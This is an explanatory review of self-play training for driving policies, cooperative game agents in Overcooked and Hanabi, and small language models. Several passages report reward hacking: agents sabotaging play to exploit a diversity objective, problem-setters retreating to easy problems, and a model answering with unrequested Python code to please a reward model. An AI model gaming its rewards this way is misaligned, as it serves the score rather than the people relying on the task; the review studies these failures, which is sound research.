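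The policies also relied too much on other drivers to make room. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked, and neither moved again. Of 56 failures inspected in Waymax, 11% happened when the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In training, most drivers lose points in a collision whoever causes it, so the other driver would usually have had a good reason to slow down, but a car that follows a fixed formula may not slow down.

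### Why the Tartu drivers did worse than Gigaflow's

The researchers suggest training larger models for longer. Model size alone is a weak explanation, because it made little difference in their early experiments. The amount of experience is a stronger explanation. Gigaflow's policy trained on 15 times as much driving as the Deep Sets network and more than 160 times as much as the transformer. After 10 billion steps, or about 95 simulated years of driving, Gigaflow's policy still could not merge reliably, and the transformer trained for only 57 years in total. But the transformer outperformed the Deep Sets network on most measures with less than a tenth of its experience, so experience does not explain everything either.

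The maps probably account for part of the gap in CARLA. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, while the Tartu policies had not trained on them and sometimes stopped in tight turns they had room to complete. Waymax is a fairer comparison because its maps were new to both systems. The overall scores are closer there, but the transformer still collided in five times as many scenarios as Gigaflow. Training with erratic drivers may have helped Gigaflow, since a policy that relies on others to behave sensibly does poorly among them.

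The difference in how often the policies ran red lights is the hardest to explain. Gigaflow almost never ran them in CARLA, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it modelled them in much the same way as they did. Its penalty for crossing a red line was no higher than theirs, and its penalty for driving against traffic was similar, at up to 0.15 per second for a car moving at 5 metres per second and 0.28 per second at 10.

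Gigaflow's drivers may have been more patient. Each 0.3-second step reduced the value of later rewards by only 0.1%, so a ten-second wait reduced it by about 3%. With at most four goals ahead, each worth 1, the wait reduced their total value by no more than 0.13, slightly less than the penalty for spending a second in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limited red lights to ten seconds in training so that discounting would not teach careful drivers to run them. The Tartu simulator had the same limit, so this explanation works only if the Tartu drivers discounted future rewards more steeply, as in the example above.

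No experiment has separated these causes. An easy first step would be to retrain the Tartu policy with the red line extended across the whole road, which would show how much of the problem comes from the line's not spanning the road.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

When a reward function lacks a rule, designers can add terms to it or show the agent how people drive. Cornelisse and colleagues (June 2026) use a much shorter reward function than Gigaflow's, with only 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

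They first train a network to imitate a small set of recorded human drives, then freeze it. Self-play then trains a second network from scratch, with a penalty for departing from the first:

training loss = ordinary self-play loss + 0.075 × D(human model, policy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of the human model. It is zero when the two are identical. The program calculates it in situations the policy encounters, including many that don't appear in the recordings of human drivers.

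In the main test, the policy drove one car among recorded human drivers, who followed their original paths whatever the policy did. A trip is clean if the car reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions the policy caused | All collisions | Left the road | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
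| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often, so the share of clean trips hardly changed. Ten minutes of data made the policy worse overall. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios, more than twice the rate of the policy with 30 minutes of data.

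The human data also changed the style of driving. Drivers trained by plain self-play rushed, because a discounted reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. They finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for drivers trained with human data, who kept greater distances and yielded more at junctions. Serious crashes also became rarer. Of the collisions the plain self-play policy caused, 23% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for a policy trained with human data.

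This method replaces Gigaflow's terms for comfort, lane position, direction and reversing. The designers still had to decide which events matter (arrivals, collisions and leaving the road) and how much. They also chose to imitate only the expert drivers of Waymo's recording vehicles, and how strongly to do so. The network does not receive the state of traffic lights as an input, and no reward term covers them, so the policy cannot learn to stop because a light is red. The method has therefore not yet been tested on the problem that the Tartu reward failed to solve.

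On 200 especially difficult scenarios, the policies trained with human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Some of these collisions were nearly impossible to avoid, because recorded drivers cut in without reacting.

### Dropping the reward for arriving

An earlier system needs even less reward but far more human data. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) compares each simulated driver with a large model of human traffic that observes the whole scene, while the policy itself observes only its surroundings. The designers kept penalties of 0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road, and tested what else the reward needed. The table gives realism scores from a Waymo benchmark, which compares simulated traffic with recordings of real drivers.

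| Training signal | Realism |
|---|---|
| Goal reward and penalties | 0.70 |
| Goal reward and penalties, plus a bonus for each action the human model rates as likely | 0.69 |
| Goal reward and penalties, plus a divergence penalty | 0.73 |
| Penalties and a divergence penalty, no goal reward | 0.74 |

The reward for arriving was unnecessary with the divergence penalty, because the human model already describes drivers heading to a destination. The bonus for likely actions worked less well because it pushes the policy towards the single most common choice, while real drivers in the same position choose differently from one another.

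The remaining part of the reward is the easiest to state: do not crash and do not leave the road. But most of the specification now comes from the human model, along with any faults in that model's data. The realism score has the same weakness. Chang and colleagues show a case in which their car drove safely straight on and lost points because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. When sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to crash, simulated drivers score better on the benchmark if they crash too.

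These methods need much less computing power than Gigaflow, though the tests differ too much to compare their results directly.

| System | Hardware | Training time | Simulated steps | Human driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 8 GPUs | under 10 days | 1 trillion | none |
| Sisask and colleagues, transformer | 1 GPU | 8–10 days | about 18 billion | none |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 consumer GPU | 15 hours | 20 billion | from 10 minutes to 30 hours |
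| Chang and colleagues | 1 GPU | 24–48 hours | 1 billion | a large set of Waymo recordings |

The last row does not include the time needed to train the human traffic model.

A third approach adds more rules and more kinds of road user instead of human examples. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built by the company Applied Intuition. Its reward is similar to Gigaflow's but adds rules for red lights and stop signs, including a minimum time that a car must stay nearly still at a sign. The learning agents share the streets with scripted road users, including jaywalkers, construction workers and cars that follow a formula. The company presents the scripted road users as a way to stop the policy from adapting only to copies of itself.

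Its policy, trained on 16 GPUs, scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. The result shows that a policy can reach a high benchmark score without demonstrations, but not which addition helped. People also had to write a large amount of specification in the form of rules and scripted characters.

### From simulated boxes to camera images

All these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, took a step towards real cameras in three stages:

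1. They trained a policy in the style of Gigaflow, with random reward weights and exact positions as input.
2. A larger network learned to copy it from simple rendered pictures in which cars are boxes and lanes are strips. The larger network controlled all the vehicles while the first policy showed what it would have done in each situation.
3. They adapted only the part of the larger network that processes images, using real camera pictures paired with rendered versions of the same scenes. The part that plans the route stayed as it was.

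In a test with a small network, learning from the first policy took about 3,000 times fewer steps than using reinforcement learning directly on the pictures to reach the same score.

The resulting policy averaged 38.5 on HUGSIM, a benchmark in which policies drive through photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. On NAVSIM-v2, a more limited test that uses real camera images, it scored 50.1 and the imitation-trained network scored 48.3, but another imitation model trained with additional simulated data reached 54.7.

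In HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the self-play policy scored 21.6 and the imitation policy 32.5. The self-play policy tended to give way to these vehicles and get stuck, while the imitation policy drove fast enough to escape. Across the whole benchmark, the imitation policy was moving at an average of 5.3 metres per second when it collided, compared with 2.0 for the self-play policy, so the score partly favours a more dangerous driving style.

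These results come from benchmarks in a box world that leaves out the debris, bad weather and unusual obstacles found on real streets. The Tartu researchers consider their policies' collision and off-road rates too high for real roads. Before testing a policy in the city, they plan to train with hidden objects and faulty detections, and to add rewards or human examples for the rules the policies did not learn through self-play.

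## Overcooked and Hanabi: training with varied partners

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by exploiting anyone else. Self-play can still fail by producing conventions that work only between copies of the same agent.

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor. They share 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and get nothing if they bump into each other.

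| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

A self-play agent starts by choosing at random. Once it chooses left slightly more often than right, keeping left scores higher, so training strengthens the habit until the agent always keeps left. Another run may produce an agent that always keeps right. Each agent gets the maximum score of 1 with a copy of itself, so the training scores don't reveal a problem. If half of all runs end on each side, agents from separate runs score 0.5 together on average.

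Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, contrast cooperative games with zero-sum games, where self-play keeps producing new situations because each player gains by exploiting the other. In a cooperative game, neither player has any reason to abandon a convention that works.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner without practising together first. In the strict sense, the partner comes from a separate run of the same training method, and the pair's result is called a cross-play score. If the partner can be of any kind, including a person, researchers call the task ad hoc teamplay.

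### Collisions in the kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a test from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. Early in training, the researchers also rewarded the agents for steps such as filling the pot, then gradually reduced these shaped rewards to zero.

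The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, the method behind the Capture the Flag agents. A third kind practised with a network that imitated people, based on about eight recorded games per kitchen. They then paired every agent with a second imitation network, built from different recordings, as a stand-in for a person. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with an imitator did far better with the stand-in than they did.

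In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk around in one particular direction. They kept colliding with people who came the other way until the people switched direction.

In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with an imitator scored significantly higher overall than the other two agents. It led in three of the five kitchens and about matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

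Self-play agents beat human experts at Go and Dota 2 without playing against people during training. Carroll's group explains that a human mistake in a zero-sum game can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game it hurts both players, especially if the agent's plan depended on the human making the right move.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Population-based training did not solve the problem because its agents trained together, and a shared reward encourages them all to play alike. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, kept the partners apart. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

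1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs, so that they can arrive at different conventions.
2. Keep three frozen copies of each: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners of varying skill.
3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96. They cannot learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the corridor, this pool would contain some partners that keep left, some that keep right and some that wander. An agent that could see its partner's first step would learn to respond to it.

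Each run lasted a billion steps, so the whole method takes about 33 times as much training as one self-play agent. Saving the early copies requires no extra training, and including them mattered more than the number of runs. The table shows the average number of soups delivered when each agent is paired with a network that imitates people.

| Self-play runs | Copies kept from each run | Soups delivered |
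|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 3 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 32 | finished agent only | 4.7 |

Training with 12 partners of mixed skill worked better than training with 32 experts. One likely reason is that people in the study often stood still, which expert agents rarely do.

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with agents from several training methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitator. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, though the preference over the imitator-trained agent was barely statistically significant.

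### Separate runs, similar habits

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to produce different conventions. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five sets of four self-play agents. On average, a set covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one set all four agents preferred the same one.

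The average is what chance would produce, since four independent random choices cover 2.7 landmarks on average. Four runs are therefore too few, and 32 would almost certainly cover all four landmarks. The *Overcooked* results are stronger evidence of a shared habit. Across 20 self-play agents, about 80% of the recorded cooking actions were fetching onions or putting them in the pot, and the agents almost never served a soup. An agent trained with such partners gets little practice at fetching onions itself. But agents that almost never serve soup have not learned the game well, so weak training may explain some of the similarity.

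PopGen uses a language model to create deliberate differences between partners. The model writes many short descriptions of how a cook might behave, such as one who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, selects the best, and writes a program to carry out each one. A second model checks whether the program's behaviour in play matches the description, and a third suggests corrections. Finally, one agent trains with all the programs through reinforcement learning, playing more often with those it does badly with.

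Teiletche's group compared PopGen with several methods, including CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which trains partners to be incompatible with one another. They tested each agent with four scripted partners it had never met. These are the *Overcooked* rewards:

| Source of training partners | Average over test partners | With the worst test partner |
|---|---|---|
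| PopGen | 121 | 31 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| Separate self-play runs | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 41 | 0 |

Across four games, PopGen's agent had the highest average score with 14 of the 16 test partners. Its lead over CoMeDi in *Overcooked* is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. The comparison also puts Fictitious Co-Play at a disadvantage, since it used four self-play runs here instead of 32. No people took part in the tests. The test partners were hand-written programs with fixed roles, such as filling the pot and never serving, so they resembled PopGen's own training partners more than people do.

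### Partners that sabotage

Training an adversary is a more direct way to find an agent's weaknesses, but the usual reward for an adversary fails in a cooperative game. Suppose the partner in the corridor can also block the way, in which case the pair loses 1 point whatever the agent does. A partner rewarded for lowering the agent's score will always block. The agent cannot improve its result, so it learns nothing about people who keep right.

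Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use a similar example and propose a restriction on the adversary:

choose partner p to minimise J(agent, p), provided that p is a best response to at least one policy q

Blocking is never a best response, because keeping left or right always does better. Keeping right is allowed, since it is the best response to a partner who keeps right. The worst permitted partner for an agent that always keeps left therefore keeps right, and the score is 0. If the agent instead chooses each side half the time, it is guaranteed an average of 0.5 with any permitted partner.

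A program cannot check every possible q, so rational policy gradient gives each adversarial partner a training companion called a manipulator. The partner learns to score well with its manipulator in a separate copy of the game. The manipulator learns to play in ways that teach the partner habits that clash with the agent's. To do this, it calculates how a change in its own play would alter the partner's next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

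Sabotage also spoils attempts to train a diverse population. A common objective rewards each member for scoring well with itself and badly with the others:

objective for member i = J(i, i) − λ × average of J(i, j) over the other members j

A low score with other members of the population is meant to indicate a different convention, but an agent can also score low by deliberately playing badly. In one of Lauffer's examples, changing a single move lowers a pair's own score from 1 to 0.9 and a cross-play score from 0 to −1. With λ at 0.25, the pair loses 0.1 and gains 0.25, so training favors the new move even though it is worse with every partner. This reward hacking of the diversity objective teaches agents to be bad partners. Diversity measures can also mislead in competitive games, but a useless policy there only takes up space in the population.

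The same thing happened in a small *Overcooked* kitchen. Lauffer's group trained populations of agents in three ways and measured how each agent scored with a copy of itself and with other agents.

| Training | With itself | With another member |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity objective above | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Diversity objective with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

Agents in the first two populations had learned to stand in front of the plates so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish, although the populations look extremely diverse. To guard against this, CoMeDi sometimes switches an agent's partner midway through a training game, so that the agent cannot easily tell when failure will be rewarded. But Lauffer and colleagues point out that an agent can sabotage a game without knowing who its partner is, as in their one-move example.

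CoMeDi's partners can still be useful. In the user study in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, CoMeDi's agent was the only one to exceed the average score people achieved with an expert human partner.

Rational policy gradient also found a real weakness in a frozen self-play agent that normally scored 240 in the small kitchen. The agent relied on both cooks walking clockwise. With a partner that played sensibly but walked the other way, the pair scored 4.6. Since incompatible habits exist in this kitchen, the score of 240 between members of the third population suggests that they had learned to accommodate each other.

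In a coin-collecting game, the results depended on how the researchers rewarded the adversarial partner. A self-play agent scored 0.96 with a permitted partner trained only to lower its score, but 0.16 with one trained to maximize the gap between the self-play agent's score and another agent's score with the same partner. An agent trained against permitted adversaries scored 0.88 and 0.72 in the same two tests.

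Training a diverse population this way took about three times as long as training one with the plain diversity objective, which itself took about twice as long as self-play. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the procedure always produces partners that meet the restriction, and they did not test the agents with people.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the cook

In 2019, Carroll's group suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchen layouts might learn more general ways to coordinate, even by self-play. Jha and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call cross-environment cooperation, in which a single agent plays with a copy of itself in a new layout every game.

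The first experiment used a grid on which two players must reach different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on a fixed convention such as "I go up, you go down". Changing the squares and starting points every game makes a memorised route useless, so the agent has to look at where its partner is. An agent trained this way scored 0.931, against 0.955 for perfect play, when paired with partners from other runs on a fixed layout excluded from its training. Fictitious Co-Play agents adapted to new partners on the layout they had trained on, but failed when the squares moved.

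For *Overcooked*, the group wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained each method for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at their simulator's top speed on one GPU. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T scored nothing. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's moves. Each of these agents had practised in only one kitchen, so their failure is weak evidence about how well they handle new partners. Cross-play in the five standard kitchens is a better test, because Fictitious Co-Play and E3T had trained there and the new method had not. The new method still scored higher than both.

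The new agent kept only part of its advantage with human partners. In a study with 80 participants in two of the standard kitchens, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T.

Training in varied surroundings helps most when a convention depends on the layout. An agent could still learn a convention that works in any layout, such as keeping left in every corridor, and self-play drivers could likewise learn to rely on others to give way at every kind of junction. Jha and colleagues leave combining varied kitchens with other training methods to future work.

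### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with no layout to vary. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players give one another a limited number of hints about colour or number. They try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

Hints in Hanabi leave room for private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Other-play rules out some of these codes. The designer lists the game's symmetries, for example that swapping two colours changes nothing important. The agent must then treat red and yellow alike, so separate training runs cannot give them different arbitrary meanings.

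Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a public test known as AH2AC2. Its partners are networks that first imitated people in about 148,000 games and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Entrants may use only 3,079 of the human games. They play 1,000 games with the partners through a server, which prevents them from training on the test. These were the average scores in June 2025:

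| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human games) | 21.0 | not tested |
| Practice with an imitator | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Human-like partners with each other | 22.8 | 20.9 |

In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning, another method for zero-shot coordination, came within two points of the human-like partners. In the three-player game, the best entrant was DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi, and it was more than six points behind. It played only 100 games, and its score is a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

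In Hanabi, Fictitious Co-Play beat ordinary self-play but did much worse than in *Overcooked*, even with 144 partners from 36 runs. The group trained only one such agent, so its exact score is uncertain. A few runs will cover both directions around a ring-shaped kitchen, but Hanabi players can agree on a vast number of hint systems, and 36 runs may easily miss the ones that people use.

The human-like partners also have limits. They all learned from players on one website who share a family of conventions. They can respond to what happened earlier in a game, but unlike people, they do not learn a partner's habits from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with real people can fully validate these partners.

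### What the score leaves out

In Strouse's study, people liked the highest-scoring agent best, but their preferences did not always match the scores. Teams with the imitator-trained agent delivered about as many soups as teams with an agent from the jointly trained population, yet people significantly preferred the imitator-trained agent, even though they earned 10 cents for every soup. One participant wanted partners who would accept tomatoes and plates from them rather than work alone.

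Scores and ratings diverged more clearly in Jha's study. E3T scored highest with people, but participants rated the agents trained on varied kitchens as more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable. These agents also bumped into people less often. The researchers suggest that getting out of someone's way, or going along with an inefficient plan, can lower an agent's score while making it a better partner.

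More varied partners cannot correct this if they all pursue the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, in a kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves. Every successful self-play partner makes onion soup, so an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play has never played with a partner that had another plan, and it spoils the tomato soup. The paper proposes adding partners with other preferences, even when those preferences lower the score. Gigaflow did something similar by giving its drivers different reward weights. Designers still have to guess which preferences people might have.

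Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and may produce poor partners if that function does not match how people approach the task. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, likewise argue that rewards for completed tasks miss a partner's preferences. They add a reward for learning several clearly different ways of acting. A second part of the agent watches the partner and chooses among these, but it still picks whichever earns the most team reward.

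## Language models: self-play scored by rules and by reward models

A language model can practise against a copy of itself at any text-based task whose result can be scored. The score can come from the rules of a game, a program that checks answers, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to rate responses. Researchers have mostly tried this on small models. The models in the experiments below have at most 14 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading commercial systems, so the results are better evidence about training methods than about what language models can do.

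### Three small games as practice for reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a bargaining game called Simple Negotiation. One model played both sides. Its prompt specified which side it was on, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. It was rewarded only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

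The group tested the models on eight sets of questions, six of them in mathematics, to see whether practice at games such as tic-tac-toe improves reasoning in general.

The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, and a model that plays both gets opposite rewards for the same game. The training method therefore subtracts what each side normally scores:

adjusted reward = result − running average for that side of that game

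If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.4 and the second −0.4, subtracting each player's average makes a win, worth 1, count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The table shows average scores on the eight tests. For comparison, the group also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model.

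| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2 points or less. Part of the benefit may therefore come from something ordinary training also provides, such as the habit of working through a problem before answering.

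Training on one game produced most of the gain. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after training on Kuhn poker alone. Adding the other two games raised this by 1.1 points, though the poker-only model did better on one of the eight tests. Training on several games made more difference to how well the model played games. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model trained on all three games won 59.5% on average across those games and three unfamiliar ones. The best single-game model won 52.9%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

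Liu and colleagues also tried fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Training against either of two other language models helped at first, but performance then levelled off below that of self-play. The win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, which the group takes as a sign that the trained model was exploiting a single opponent's habits. But ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate, and the self-play win rate is no help as a comparison, because a self-play agent wins about half its games against recent copies however much it learns. The reasoning tests are better evidence for self-play. Because the group used only one fixed opponent at a time, the experiment can't show whether a population of opponents would have done better than self-play.

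Training the smallest model took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips, and the gains began to level off in longer runs. The group saw no significant reward hacking but warns that a model could still find a way to win without useful reasoning.

### Programs that fight a growing history of rivals

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did use a history of opponents. Its experiment uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits the programs, and an evolutionary search selects which ones to keep. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

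The researchers start with one program and evolve a second to beat it. In each later round, they evolve a new program to do well in a battle against all the earlier winners. A battle between N programs is worth N points, spread evenly over time, and the programs still running at each moment share the points for that moment. A program therefore scores more by surviving longer and by eliminating rivals. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5.

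A single round produced programs that specialized against their own training opponents. The researchers evolved one program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but on average each beat or tied only 27.9%.

The researchers then ran the full method from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners against 317 human-written ones. On average, later winners beat or tied a larger share. One of the best beat 80% and tied another 4%. The average rose even when each new program had to beat only the latest winner, though the search could still start by modifying any earlier winner. A longer history had a clearer effect on rock-paper-scissors cycles, reducing them by 77% when it held ten opponents instead of one.

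Programs from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, increasingly doing well and badly against the same human opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. The tendency is weak and shows up only across many runs. Still, a population built from separate runs may be less varied in behaviour than the differences in its code suggest. Agents trained separately by self-play in *Overcooked* also had similar habits.

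The human-written programs are unfamiliar opponents, but they are not adversaries built to beat the winners. A single round of Kumar and colleagues' search produced a program tailored to beat one target, but they do not report using this method to attack the finished winners.

Even here, the researchers had to fix the rules by modifying the simulator to handle edge cases that the language model's programs exploited, such as numbers that grew extremely large.

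### Models that set their own problems

A model can invent problems for itself to solve instead of playing a game. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model writes and solves small programming problems, without anyone supplying problems or answers. A computer checks the model's answers by running the code. For a function that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to work out what it returns for 3, find an input that gives 7, or reconstruct the function from examples.

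The checker settles whether an answer is right, but the problem-setter also needs a reward, and there is no simple test of whether a problem is worth solving. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, a successor to Absolute Zero, base this reward on difficulty:

| Problem | Reward for setting it |
|---|---|
| Invalid, for example because the code does not run | −1 |
| Valid, but no attempt solves it | 0 |
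| Valid, and at least one attempt solves it | 1 − share of attempts that solve it |

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, a problem it solves once earns the setter 0.875, and a problem it solves every time earns 0. This gives the setter a reason to look for problems that are difficult but possible.

When one model did both jobs, it settled on easy problems anyway. Its success rate rose steadily and levelled off within 200 training steps, because it had learned to write correctly formatted problems that it could reliably solve. The penalty for invalid problems may encourage this. Suppose a harder type of problem is valid 60% of the time and the solver gets half of the valid ones right. The problem-setter earns an average of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is less than the 0 it gets for a safe, easy problem. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, since problem-setters facing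 a separate solver had the same penalty and went on making harder problems.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside check. It trains two copies of a model separately, one to set problems and one to solve them. The setter gets a higher reward when the solver's repeated answers to a problem disagree. According to *SPADE* (2026), two copies worked better than one, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Harder problems are more useful for practice only if the solver learns from correct answers, and *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated share of correct training answers fell from 79% to 63%.

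Other projects have met similar limits. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that gains in several self-play systems stalled or reversed in long runs, and mentions reward hacking by the problem-setter as one explanation. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that problems can look varied while testing the same skills, and that a setter that avoids repetition only within each batch can return to old types of problem in later rounds.

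In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) conclude that controlling which problems enter training matters more than adjusting the reward. With a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on whether the solver agreed with itself, but no reward prevented collapse without the filter. Collapse came even faster when the setter had access to correct answers but the solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself.

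Performance does not always level off within the lengths of training that researchers have tried. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about images whose average accuracy was still rising in its fifth and last round. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a longer run on mathematical proofs. Besides posing and solving problems, the model rates each new problem by how relevant it is to the unsolved target problems and how clean and natural it looks. The program Lean checks the proofs, but the choice of practice problems depends on the model's own judgement. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 671 billion that had four attempts at each.

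### A game scored by a reward model

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a reward model to score the responses. One language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes requests as the Challenger and responds to them as the Solver. The Solver is trained to raise the reward model's score, and the Challenger is trained to lower it.

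The Solver writes several responses to each request. Let V be their average score:

Solver's signal for a response = its score − V

Challenger's signal for a request = average V over all requests − V for this one

If four responses score 2, 4, 6 and 8, then V is 5, and the Solver learns to write more responses like the last two. If the average over all requests is 7, the Challenger's signal is 7 − 5 = 2, so it learns to write more requests like this one. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the Challenger from producing meaningless text.

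This purely competitive version, LSP-Zero, sometimes degenerated into nonsense despite the penalty. Often, the Solver answered most requests with Python code, even when they didn't ask for code, because the reward model used at the time scored such answers highly.

Kuba's group responded by adding a second reward for quality. A frozen copy of the original model gives each request and response up to seven points, one for each criterion they meet, such as whether the request is clear or the response is useful. The Solver receives these points in addition to the reward model's score. The Challenger receives the average of these points, so it is now rewarded for clear requests with good answers as well as for difficult requests.

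| Request | V | Average quality | Challenger's reward without quality | Challenger's reward with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear but difficult | 4 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In this example, the competitive game alone gives nonsense the higher reward, and adding the quality reward reverses that ranking. The added reward also means the game is no longer zero-sum. The group found that training with this reward could continue more or less indefinitely.

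GPT-4o evaluated the trained models by comparing their responses with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions. If the original model were compared with itself, it would win a third of the comparisons and tie another third.

| Training | Win rate starting from the original model | Win rate after further training of the model in the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests | 40.9% | – |
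| LSP-Zero | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% | 43.1% |

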